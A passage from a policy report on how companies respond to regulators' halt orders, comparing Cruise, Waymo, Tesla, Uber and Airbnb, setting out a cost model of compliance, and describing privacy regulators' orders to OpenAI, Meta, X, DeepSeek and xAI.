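- In June 2024 the CPUC's penalty came to $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty for failing to report the crash fully, according to Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. In the consent order published by NHTSA, Cruise also stated that it had amended four earlier reports that lacked necessary details.
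- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Federal prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if the company breaks the agreement.

The fines add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since buying it, so the fines alone would not have changed much.

On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, though the California State Assembly dates the announcement to October. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

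### Did the suspension finish Cruise?

The order ended Cruise's driverless service in California within hours, but it did not directly cause the company's pause in other states or General Motors' eventual exit from the business. No authority in Arizona or Texas had told Cruise to stop. The company said it paused there to rebuild public trust, though an NHTSA investigation opened on 16 October also gave it good reason for caution. In 2024 Cruise returned to Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with safety drivers in the cars. Waymo kept operating throughout, but General Motors finally gave up on Cruise, citing the time and money the business would still need and the growing competition.

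Lost trust also made Cruise's suspension harder to lift. Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete video of the crash, as well as what had gone wrong with the car, before the DMV would consider reinstating its permits. A software fault is easier to fix. The DMV suspended Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer that operates mainly in China, after one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, and the company fixed the code immediately. Pony.ai had further trouble with the DMV over its safety drivers but was allowed to test with a driver again by the end of 2022.

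A permit that officials can suspend overnight gives a firm a strong reason to obey, but also a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Cruise's staff may have been thinking mostly about hostile news coverage, as Quinn Emanuel concluded, but they also knew that the company's expansion depended on the agencies they were briefing. An AI developer that could lose its licence after one bad incident would face the same temptation. Its regulator would need an independent way to learn about incidents, as the DMV had when another agency mentioned that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

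### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

Tesla sells cars with driver-assistance software that it has marketed as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A person has to supervise the software at all times, so Tesla could sell it without a driverless-car permit. The DMV objected that the names suggested no supervision was needed. In November 2023 it filed accusations against the two licences Tesla needed to manufacture and sell cars in California, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. Tesla later dropped the phrase "full self-driving capability" but kept using "Autopilot".

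An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in 2025 and sided with the DMV. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

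Tesla dropped the "Autopilot" brand in California and changed how it used "Full Self-Driving" to make clear when a driver must supervise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). Sales never stopped, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid a suspension. The agency said it was "pleased" (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

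Tesla complied roughly on the deadline, which came more than two years after the accusations. The DMV could stop Cruise in a morning because the driverless-car rules let it suspend first and hold a hearing later. In Tesla's case the hearing came first, and Tesla kept both its licences and its brand name while it waited. Withdrawing a licence is not much faster than a lawsuit if the authority must hold a full hearing first. Giving up a brand name in one state is also a much smaller concession than withdrawing the software, so the episode is weak evidence of how Tesla would respond to an order to switch the software off.

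### Waymo and partial restrictions

The DMV rewrote its rules after the Cruise affair. Since 28 April 2026 it has been able to reduce a company's fleet, restrict its hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car. Before that, the department had taken formal action against only two driverless-car developers, Pony.ai and Cruise. A regulator that can only shut down a company's whole business tends not to do so, as the DMV did not with Cruise in August 2023.

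The DMV soon used the new powers. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May 2026 over a problem with construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work areas. It resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

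On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applied to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that it will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

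Waymo then took its robotaxis off freeways in its other markets too, although the order applied only in California, according to Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101, but said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. It kept running its service on city streets and testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

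Cruise and Waymo both halted more of their operations than California had ordered, probably because a software fault can affect their cars in any city, and a crash in Phoenix a week after California's warning would be very hard to defend in court. Firms have also stopped without an order. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, paused all its driverless cars after one crashed in Las Vegas in April 2025. It recalled 270 vehicles and resumed once it had updated their software.

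A company that agrees to obey an order may still struggle to carry it out. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road 1,593 times for at least two minutes each. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an emergency zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

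The new rules still rely on companies to report on themselves. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can leave a notice in the car, and the company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty for the violation itself.

### Firms that leave or say they need no permit

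Cruise stopped on the day of its suspension, and Waymo accepted its restriction without publicly contesting it. Both already had permits and wanted to keep expanding in California, so they had more to lose by defying the DMV than one day's fares. They had also chosen to apply for those permits, and companies that do so are probably more willing to obey than companies that don't.

Uber in 2016 is the better test, because it denied that it needed a permit. The permit rule alone did not stop it, and its Volvos stayed on the road for a week until the state revoked their registrations. Tesla has used a similar argument with more success. In July 2025 it opened a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in which its software did much of the driving while an employee sat at the wheel. Because of the employee, Tesla needed only the CPUC's ordinary permit for chauffeured cars. This may be a fair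 reading of the law, but it leaves the DMV with no driverless permit to suspend if the service goes wrong. Some proposals would require a licence to release a powerful AI model, and a developer could try to avoid needing one by calling its release a research preview.

Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona, and Pony.ai also left California after getting its permit back. In both cases California got what its order required, because the cars were no longer on its roads. But the risk moved with the cars, and in 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

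## When obeying costs less than disobeying

Cruise took its driverless cars off San Francisco's streets within hours of an order it publicly disputed. Uber had carried passengers in the same city for almost three years after officials first told it to stop. The companies responded differently largely because they had different things to gain or lose by continuing to operate.

The economist Gary Becker (1968) argued in *Crime and punishment* that people break the law when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose through punishment. The expected punishment is roughly its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as well as a certain $100 fine. A government can therefore influence lawbreaking by changing the chance of catching offenders, the size of the punishment, or its form, such as a fine or prison.

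### The terms of the comparison

A company facing a halt order has more to weigh than a fine. In a simple version of the model, it does better by disobeying if

D × T + r × M > p × F + q × L + H

The left side is the gain from disobeying and the right side is the expected penalty:

- D is the daily profit the company keeps by staying open, and T is the number of days it stays open.
- M is market position, meaning the value of the customers, suppliers and investors it would lose to competitors by closing.
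- r is the chance that the rule changes, or that the company gets permission to operate. It multiplies M because customers of an illegal service are worth little in the long run if the service never becomes legal.
- p is the chance of a fine, and F is its size.
- q is the chance of losing a permit or another point of control, and L is what the company would lose with it.
- H is personal liability, measured by what the managers who make the decision would pay to avoid the risk of prosecution.

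These terms affect one another. The developer of a popular service, for example, has a better chance of getting the rule changed and may also receive a smaller fine.

### A worked example from Pennsylvania

Uber launched in Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, in February 2014 without state authority. On 1 July, administrative law judges issued a cease-and-desist order that took effect immediately. Uber kept operating and applied for temporary authority, which took effect about seven weeks later. By then it had provided 122,998 unlicensed trips, nearly 42,000 of them after the order, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Upholds $11.4 Million Uber Penalty for 2014* (2016). The commission called Uber's early launch an "intentional and calculated business decision".

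The California Public Utilities Commission's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) assumed an average fare of $10, of which Uber kept 20%. At that rough rate of $2 a trip, Uber earned about $84,000 from the 42,000 trips after the Pennsylvania order. Its profit on them was probably lower and may have been negative. Primack (2015) reported that, according to a document for investors, Uber had an operating loss of $470 million on revenue of $415 million, probably for 2014.

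Uber's market position was worth much more. In June 2014 its chief executive wrote that investors had valued the company at $17 billion and that it operated in 128 cities, which works out to an average of $133 million per city. Suppose that closing for seven weeks would have cost Uber 5% of that average, or $6.6 million, and that it had an even chance of becoming legal. The 5% and the even chance are both guesses, and Pittsburgh may well have been worth less than Uber's average city.

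Uber eventually paid $3.5 million, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves $3.5 Million Settlement with Uber* (2017). Dividing that sum equally among the unlicensed trips assigns about $1.2 million to those made after the order. The example treats this fine as certain. The last two terms start at zero because Uber had no state permit to lose yet and the complaint named companies rather than managers.

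With these figures, Uber gains $3.4 million by disobeying, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each row below changes only one term.

| Change | Gain | Expected penalty | Better choice for Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4m | $1.2m | Disobey |
| Daily profit falls to zero | $3.3m | $1.2m | Disobey |
| Closing costs 1% of the city's value instead of 5% | $0.7m | $1.2m | Obey |
| Chance of becoming legal falls from 50% to 10% | $0.7m | $1.2m | Obey |
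| Fine is $1,000 a day | $3.4m | $0.05m | Disobey |
| Fine is the commission's original $11.4m for all trips | $3.4m | $3.9m | Obey, narrowly |
| Fine is the $49.9m that the judges recommended for all trips | $3.4m | $17.0m | Obey |
| Uber faces a 5% chance of losing the city for good | $3.4m | $7.8m | Obey |
| Managers would pay $3m to avoid the risk of prosecution | $3.4m | $4.2m | Obey |

Uber's settlement came to about $28 a trip, 14 times its assumed commission, but disobeying could still be profitable because of the market Uber was trying to win, so daily profit matters little in this case. An AI developer whose customers can switch to a competitor's model might make a similar calculation.

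Losing the city would cost so much that, in this example, even a 2% chance of a permanent ban would make obeying the better choice. Pennsylvania instead approved temporary authority for Uber, with conditions on insurance, vehicles and drivers, 23 days after ordering it to stop. If the commission had refused to license any company that defied its order, Uber would have had almost no chance of becoming legal by continuing to operate. Obeying would then have cost Uber less than disobeying, even if the fine had been no larger.

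The penalty also shrank, from the $49.9 million the judges recommended in November 2015 to the $11.4 million the commission ordered the following April. The commission reduced it because Uber had changed its practices to meet the conditions on its new authority and had caused no significant compliance problems since, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Orders $11.4 Million Penalty Against Uber for Operating Without Authority* (2016). One commissioner also called ride-hailing "very popular with consumers". The state's governor and leading lawmakers urged a further reduction, according to Fox Business' *Pennsylvania reinstates $11M fine against Uber after appeal*. Uber pointed to Lyft, which had settled a similar complaint for $250,000, according to CIO's *Pennsylvania slapped Uber with an $11.4 million fine*. A company that expects this kind of reduction will give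 little weight to the statutory maximum.

### When a fine becomes a fee

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter distinguished two ways of using money to control behaviour. A price is what someone pays to do something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, doing a little more costs a little more under a price, whereas under a sanction the cost jumps as soon as someone crosses the legal limit.

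Uber asked Pennsylvania's regulator to cap its fine for unlicensed trips at $1,000 a day, or roughly $200,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Reinstates Uber’s Record $11.4M Fine* (2016). At $2 a trip, Uber's commission on all those trips was about $246,000, enough to cover the capped fine. The regulator refused, arguing that it needed penalties for each trip to deal with companies that might treat breaking the law as a "cost of doing business".

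California's $20,000 fine against Uber in 2012 was even cheaper. Business Insider's *LEAKED* describes an internal memo that put Uber's San Francisco revenue at nearly $18 million in December 2013, or about $24,000 an hour. The business was smaller at the time of the fine a year earlier, but Uber could probably still have earned the money back within a day.

Cooter argued that officials should set a price on an activity when they can measure its harm but don't know how much of it to allow, and impose a sanction when they know how much to allow but can't easily measure the harm. An authority that orders a halt has decided to allow none of the activity, at least for now, so it needs a sanction. It doesn't have to calculate the exact harm done by each ride or day of operation, but it has to set the penalty well above anything the company could gain.

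Small penalties can add up to a large one if the law lets officials charge them for each day and each offence. When an Uber subsidiary withheld data from the California commission, the maximum fine for contempt was $1,000. Commission staff proposed a further $278,000, based on $2,000 a day. The commission instead counted five of the missing items as separate offences and charged $5,000 a day for most of the delay on each, which brought the total to $7.6 million. The subsidiary had reported revenue of just over $40 million for 2014.

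Uber had withheld some of this data for almost eleven months. It supplied the last of it on 13 August 2015, about four weeks after a judge at the agency first proposed a $7.3 million penalty, according to the CPUC. When the agency later threatened to suspend Uber's licence over the unpaid fine, the company said it would pay while it appealed, SFBay (2016) reported. Handing over data costs much less than closing a business, so this case is only modest evidence that large daily penalties would enforce a halt order.

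### Escalating enforcement

Regulators can also threaten to get tougher in stages. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend that a regulator start by cooperating with a company, punish it if it cheats, and forgive it once it reforms. Braithwaite had already set out the stages as a pyramid. In his example, from *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the regulator tries persuasion first, then a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid, because companies know that the regulator can go further.

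The middle of the pyramid matters because a regulator may be unwilling to use its most severe power. Braithwaite's example is an agency whose only effective sanction is to take a television station off the air. It could not justify doing that over an ordinary offence, so broadcasters have little reason to believe its threats. If its only other tool is a letter that everybody will ignore, it may not bother to send one.

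California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had this problem with Cruise in August 2023. It could only suspend or revoke the company's permits, and it chose to do neither.

Some quantitative evidence for escalating penalties comes from US air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face higher fines and closer attention. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) modelled how industrial plants respond to these rules. It estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage at its existing level. The model covers plants deciding whether to invest in cleaner equipment, not whether to shut down, but its estimates suggest that a regulator can achieve much more with the same total fines by concentrating them on repeat offenders.

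The main drawback of an enforcement pyramid is that escalating from mild sanctions to severe ones takes time. Pennsylvania settled with Uber almost three years after its first formal complaint, long after the service had become legal. A regulator dealing with an immediate danger may have to start with a suspension, which it can lift in stages as the company fixes the problem.

### The cases compared

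The ratings below for legal clarity and public support are rough judgements. Legal clarity means how clearly the law or a court had forbidden the activity when the company made its choice.

| Case | Legal clarity | Point of control | Penalty relative to gain | Personal liability | Public support for the firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, California, 2010–13 | Disputed | None used | Tiny | Not used | High | Open defiance until the rules changed |
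| Uber, Pennsylvania, 2014 | Clear after the order | None | Above commission, probably below market position | None | High | Open defiance until it gained authority |
| Uber, Portland, 2014 | Fairly clear | Future permit | Possible contempt | None | Unclear | Defiance and concealment, then a halt |
| UberPop, France, 2014–15 | Disputed | None | Small | Two managers arrested | Mixed | Defiance, then a halt within days of the arrests |
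| UberPop, Germany, 2015 | Clear after judgment | None | Very high per ride | None | Low | Switched to licensed drivers |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016–17 | Clear | None | Not tested | None | 44% of voters | Left until the state changed the law |
| Uber, London, 2017–22 | Clear | Licence, still valid during appeals | High if it lost | None | High | Stalled, but reformed |
| Uber and Lyft, California, 2020 | Clear after the injunction | None | High without a stay | None | 59% of voters | Won a stay, then changed the law |
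| Airbnb, New York, 2011–22 | Clear for hosts | None | Low, and paid by hosts | None | Unclear | Illegal rentals continued |
| Airbnb, New York, 2023 | Clear after a ruling | Registration check | Not tested | None | Unclear | Checked bookings |
| Airbnb, San Francisco, 2016–18 | Mostly clear after a ruling | Registration check | Above the fee on most bookings | None | Unclear | Settled and removed listings |
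| Airbnb, Spain, 2025 | Clear after a ruling | Listings | Six times the profit, imposed later | None | Unclear | Removed listings |
| Uber's driverless cars, San Francisco, 2016 | Disputed on weak grounds | Vehicle registrations | High once revoked | None | Unclear | Defiance for a week, then a halt |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Clear | Permits | Very high | None | Low | Immediate halt and over-compliance |
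| Tesla, California, 2023–26 | Disputed until the ruling | Dealer licence | High compared with a name change | None | Unclear | Changed its marketing near the deadline |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | Clear | Permits | High | None | Unclear | Accepted the restriction and over-complied |

The Pennsylvania case shows that clear law is not enough to stop a company, but a court ruling leaves it with fewer excuses. Airbnb gave way in San Francisco, New York and Spain after judges had rejected its main arguments. Public support made the largest difference to what happened next. Uber was popular in California, Pennsylvania and London, and in each place it eventually got new rules or a new licence. But popular services also tend to be valuable, so the effect of public support is hard to separate from that of market position.

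### Which tools work best

The cases support this ranking, from the most effective tool to the least:

1. Permit withdrawal, if it takes effect immediately. Cruise and Waymo complied promptly, and Uber took its Volvos off San Francisco's roads on the day it lost their registrations. London's refusal to renew Uber's licence did not stop the service because the licence stayed valid during the appeals.
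2. Duties on intermediaries. Requiring Airbnb to check registrations reduced illegal rentals far more than fining hosts had. Cities needed years to pass these rules and defend them in court, so this tool is better suited to a permanent ban than to an emergency.
3. Injunctions. A German judgment ended UberPop's use of unlicensed drivers there, and Uber left Portland with a request for an injunction pending. But in California in 2020, a stay gave Uber and Lyft time to change the law.
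4. Criminal liability. The arrests in France probably did more than the earlier fines and car seizures, but that is a single case with several other explanations. California law already allowed up to three months in jail for an officer or employee of a charter carrier who disobeyed the commission. The state relied on fines and its licensing power against Uber instead.
5. Daily or per-trip penalties. These work if they grow faster than the company's gain and the company expects to pay them. Pennsylvania's penalty was too uncertain and came too late to stop Uber in 2014.
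6. One-off fines. California's $20,000 fines did not stop any of the three ride-hailing firms that received them.

The positions of permit withdrawal and one-off fines at the two ends of the list are fairly certain, but a few more cases could easily change the order of the tools between them. Authorities also often combine several tools. Germany's injunction, for instance, carried a heavy fine for each violation and might have achieved little without it.

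The table has only sixteen cases, chosen because they were famous, and nine of them involve Uber. A company that quietly obeys a letter rarely makes the news, so the table probably exaggerates how often companies resist. Authorities also did not choose their tools at random. Cruise and Waymo had applied for permits before they were ordered to stop, which suggests they were already more willing to deal with regulators than Uber was in 2010. In several cases, as in France, more than one thing changed at once.

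With the cost model, it is much easier to explain a company's decision afterwards than to predict it, because outsiders cannot measure the company's market position or its expectations about the law very well. They can choose values that fit whatever the company did.

### Obeying because it is the law

Some companies may obey because they accept that an authority has the right to give the order, even when disobeying would be more profitable. Braithwaite assumes that most companies comply with most laws "simply because it is the law". He also thinks the same executives can care about profit at one moment and about being law-abiding at another.

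Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing home inspections in places where the authorities never took legal action over a broken standard. For-profit homes still quite often agreed to expensive changes, and managers said they did so because the law required it or because the inspector was right about what residents needed. In other interviews, executives whose companies had been through scandals valued a good reputation for its own sake, even when the scandal had not hurt profits.

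People can make themselves look good in interviews, and Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that managers who talked about responsibility often didn't act on it. Nursing home managers also have daily contact with the people they might harm. But the inspections are stronger evidence than the interviews, because the homes agreed to spend money when they had almost nothing to fear from refusing.

If legitimacy matters, treating every company as a likely offender could backfire. Braithwaite warns that heavy punishment makes well-meaning managers resentful and leads an industry to look for loopholes. *Responsive Regulation* also cites an estimate Chester Bowles made from his experience at the US agency that controlled prices during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if they believed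 the government would punish the evaders. Uber's behaviour in 2013 partly fits that last group, since it began using drivers without commercial licences after watching Lyft do so.

Uber's head of communications privately described the company as illegal in countries where it was still operating, so knowing the law was not enough to make it stop. Cruise did obey an order from the DMV, though it disputed the reasons for it. Cruise may have respected the agency's authority, but it also needed the agency's permission to resume operations.

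The best test would be a case in which a company obeyed a halt order even though it had little to lose by ignoring it. None of the sixteen cases clearly qualifies. In the closest one, Zoox paused its driverless cars after a 2025 crash without being ordered to, but a second crash could have harmed the company far more than the pause did.

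## Orders to AI firms from privacy and consumer regulators

Privacy regulators had been telling AI companies to stop certain activities for three years before the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national regulator ban a company from using personal data, which chatbot developers use both to train their models and to answer users. Brazil has a similar law.

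OpenAI, Meta and X did most of what these regulators wanted within days or weeks, much faster than Uber or Airbnb usually did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, replied that European law did not apply to them.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no apparent legal basis for training on so much of it. The Garante imposed the ban under Article 58 of the GDPR, and it took effect when OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Otherwise it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, according to the regulator's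 press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023).

OpenAI complied with the Garante's order and immediately stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. OpenAI could have disputed the order, since the Garante itself acknowledged that the company was not established in the EU.

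OpenAI's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the terms for reopening. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used people's data for training, and let them object to that use or ask for corrections. By the same date it had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their chats, and start asking users their age. It then had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for verifying ages.

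ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI also gave all European users a form for opting out of training. Italy's order therefore changed the service across Europe.

OpenAI promptly blocked users in Italy, but this did not help everyone the ban was meant to protect. The ban also covered people in Italy who had never used ChatGPT but whose writing OpenAI had collected for training. The same model kept running in other countries, and the Garante did not make OpenAI retrain or withdraw it. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never carrying out the information campaign, which was due after service resumed. A regulator that lifts a halt order before the company has met all its conditions gives up its best means of enforcing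 the rest.

### The fine that a court annulled

On 2 November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told users too little, failed to check their ages, failed to report a data breach and neglected the public information campaign it had earlier been ordered to run. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

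OpenAI challenged the fine in court and won. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead on cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, and the Irish regulator formally recognised the subsidiary in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the court ruled that the Garante should have passed the whole unfinished case to Ireland.

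The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as legal scholars quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* pointed out. The annulled decision had been Europe's only final GDPR penalty of its kind against a generative AI company, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

OpenAI therefore obeyed the halt order first and disputed jurisdiction later, when it contested the fine. It changed its behaviour within two days of the order, but had provided only a guarantee for the fine by the time the court annulled it.

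### How far Italians got round the block

Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN) can get round a country block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries to see how many people tried. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than expected on a scale of 0 to 100, and they averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. Some Italians also turned to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The number connecting through its "bridges", which are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by just under 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

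These figures cannot show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users regained access. The Google scale measures searches relative to other searches in the same country, not the number of people searching, and some people who looked up VPNs may never have used one. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced their earlier paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky note that they had no daily data on VPN use and that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices. Searches for "VPN" returned to their earlier level once the ban ended, according to *Beyond Code* (2025).

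Researchers have also studied the block's effects on programmers, who would have been unaffected if they had all got round it immediately, but the results conflict. The 2023 paper found that Italian programmers were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days, then recovered. The 2024 version, which covered more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000, found no significant change in overall output. *Beyond Code* estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. The block probably inconvenienced many users and was a real barrier for some, particularly at work.

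### Training on users' posts in Brazil and Ireland

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. The order was a preventive measure under the country's data protection law, issued while the investigation continued. Meta had five working days to certify that it had stopped, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. The Brazilian Report's *Meta stop mining Brazilians' data for AI* (2024) reported a threatened fine of 50,000 reais, or about $8,800, for each day Meta did not comply.

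Meta asked the ANPD to lift the order or allow more time, arguing that it was not technically feasible to confirm a complete stop by the deadline. The authority upheld the order on 10 July but gave Meta another five working days. Later that month Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil* (2024).

The ANPD's order concerned training data, so Meta did more than it required by switching off the tools. This may also have been a bargaining move, since withdrawing a product can turn its users against a regulator. Uber and Lyft knew this when they announced a shutdown in California. Meta said only that the tools would stay off while it talked to the ANPD about the authority's concerns.

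The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, except for data from people under 18. Meta had promised to notify users by email and in its apps 30 days before the new training began, and to simplify an opt-out that had taken eight steps. It also agreed to replace identifying details in the data before training. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it remained unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before the order, and what would happen to that data if it had.

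The daily fine can hardly explain Meta's behaviour. Over the 59 days that the order stood, it would have come to about $520,000, which is trivial for a company of Meta's size. But Meta had reason to avoid a longer fight with the government of Brazil, which has more than 200 million people and the second-largest number of WhatsApp users in the world.

X agreed even sooner to suspend the processing of personal data that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had challenged. The commission is X's lead regulator in the EU because X has its European headquarters in Ireland. In August 2024 the commission asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot developed by its sister company xAI. It relied on section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, an emergency power it had never used, according to its statement *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend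 its processing of personal data* (2024).

X agreed to suspend its data processing for Grok two days after the Data Protection Commission filed its case, according to Euronews' *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint* (2024). X gave the court a formal undertaking, so the judge did not need to issue an order. On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and the case ended (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X also promised to delete the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024).

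By then X had already gained much of the benefit of using the posts. The judge remarked that the company did not introduce safeguards until months after it began processing them, and that it was apparently using the data to train Grok. Deleting posts does not undo training already done on them.

### DeepSeek disputes jurisdiction

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world, and the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and banned them, with immediate effect, from processing Italian users' data, much the same order that OpenAI had obeyed in 2023.

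The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day earlier, but Italians could reportedly still use the chatbot through its website. App stores give Italian regulators a useful way to restrict a foreign company with no local office, because Apple and Google have business in Italy that they could lose, but removing an app does not block the website.

DeepSeek cooperated more readily with other regulators. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads in South Korea after that country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and it resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. DeepSeek may have learned to deal with foreign regulators, but these demands were also much easier to meet than a ban on processing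 any Italian's data.

### Grok's sexualised images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated more than three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show minors, in the eleven days from 29 December 2025. Authorities in several countries acted at about the same time. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) describes what followed in Brazil.

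Indonesia became the first country to block Grok entirely, Firstpost reported. Malaysia restored access after the company added safeguards, according to TRT World. When a government has internet providers block a service, the developer has no order to obey, so the block mainly shows what the developer will change to have access restored.

California's cease-and-desist letter of 16 January 2026 gave xAI five days to respond. X later told Brazilian officials that on 20 January it had blocked all users worldwide from making non-consensual images of real people with Grok. That was within California's deadline, but three Brazilian agencies made a joint recommendation the same day and the national blocks had already begun, so the change cannot be attributed to any single authority.

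The fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January, and it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, according to Dias. Brazilian officials also found continuing failures in their own tests. X said it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts, but the officials complained that it had supplied no technical evidence that its safeguards worked.

On 11 February the Brazilian agencies replaced their recommendation with an order. X had to prevent such images immediately and prove within five working days that it had done so, or face legal action and daily fines. Prosecutors also required monthly reports. The order covered every version of Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office and National Consumer Secretariat*, so xAI could not avoid it by releasing a slightly different model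 under a new name.

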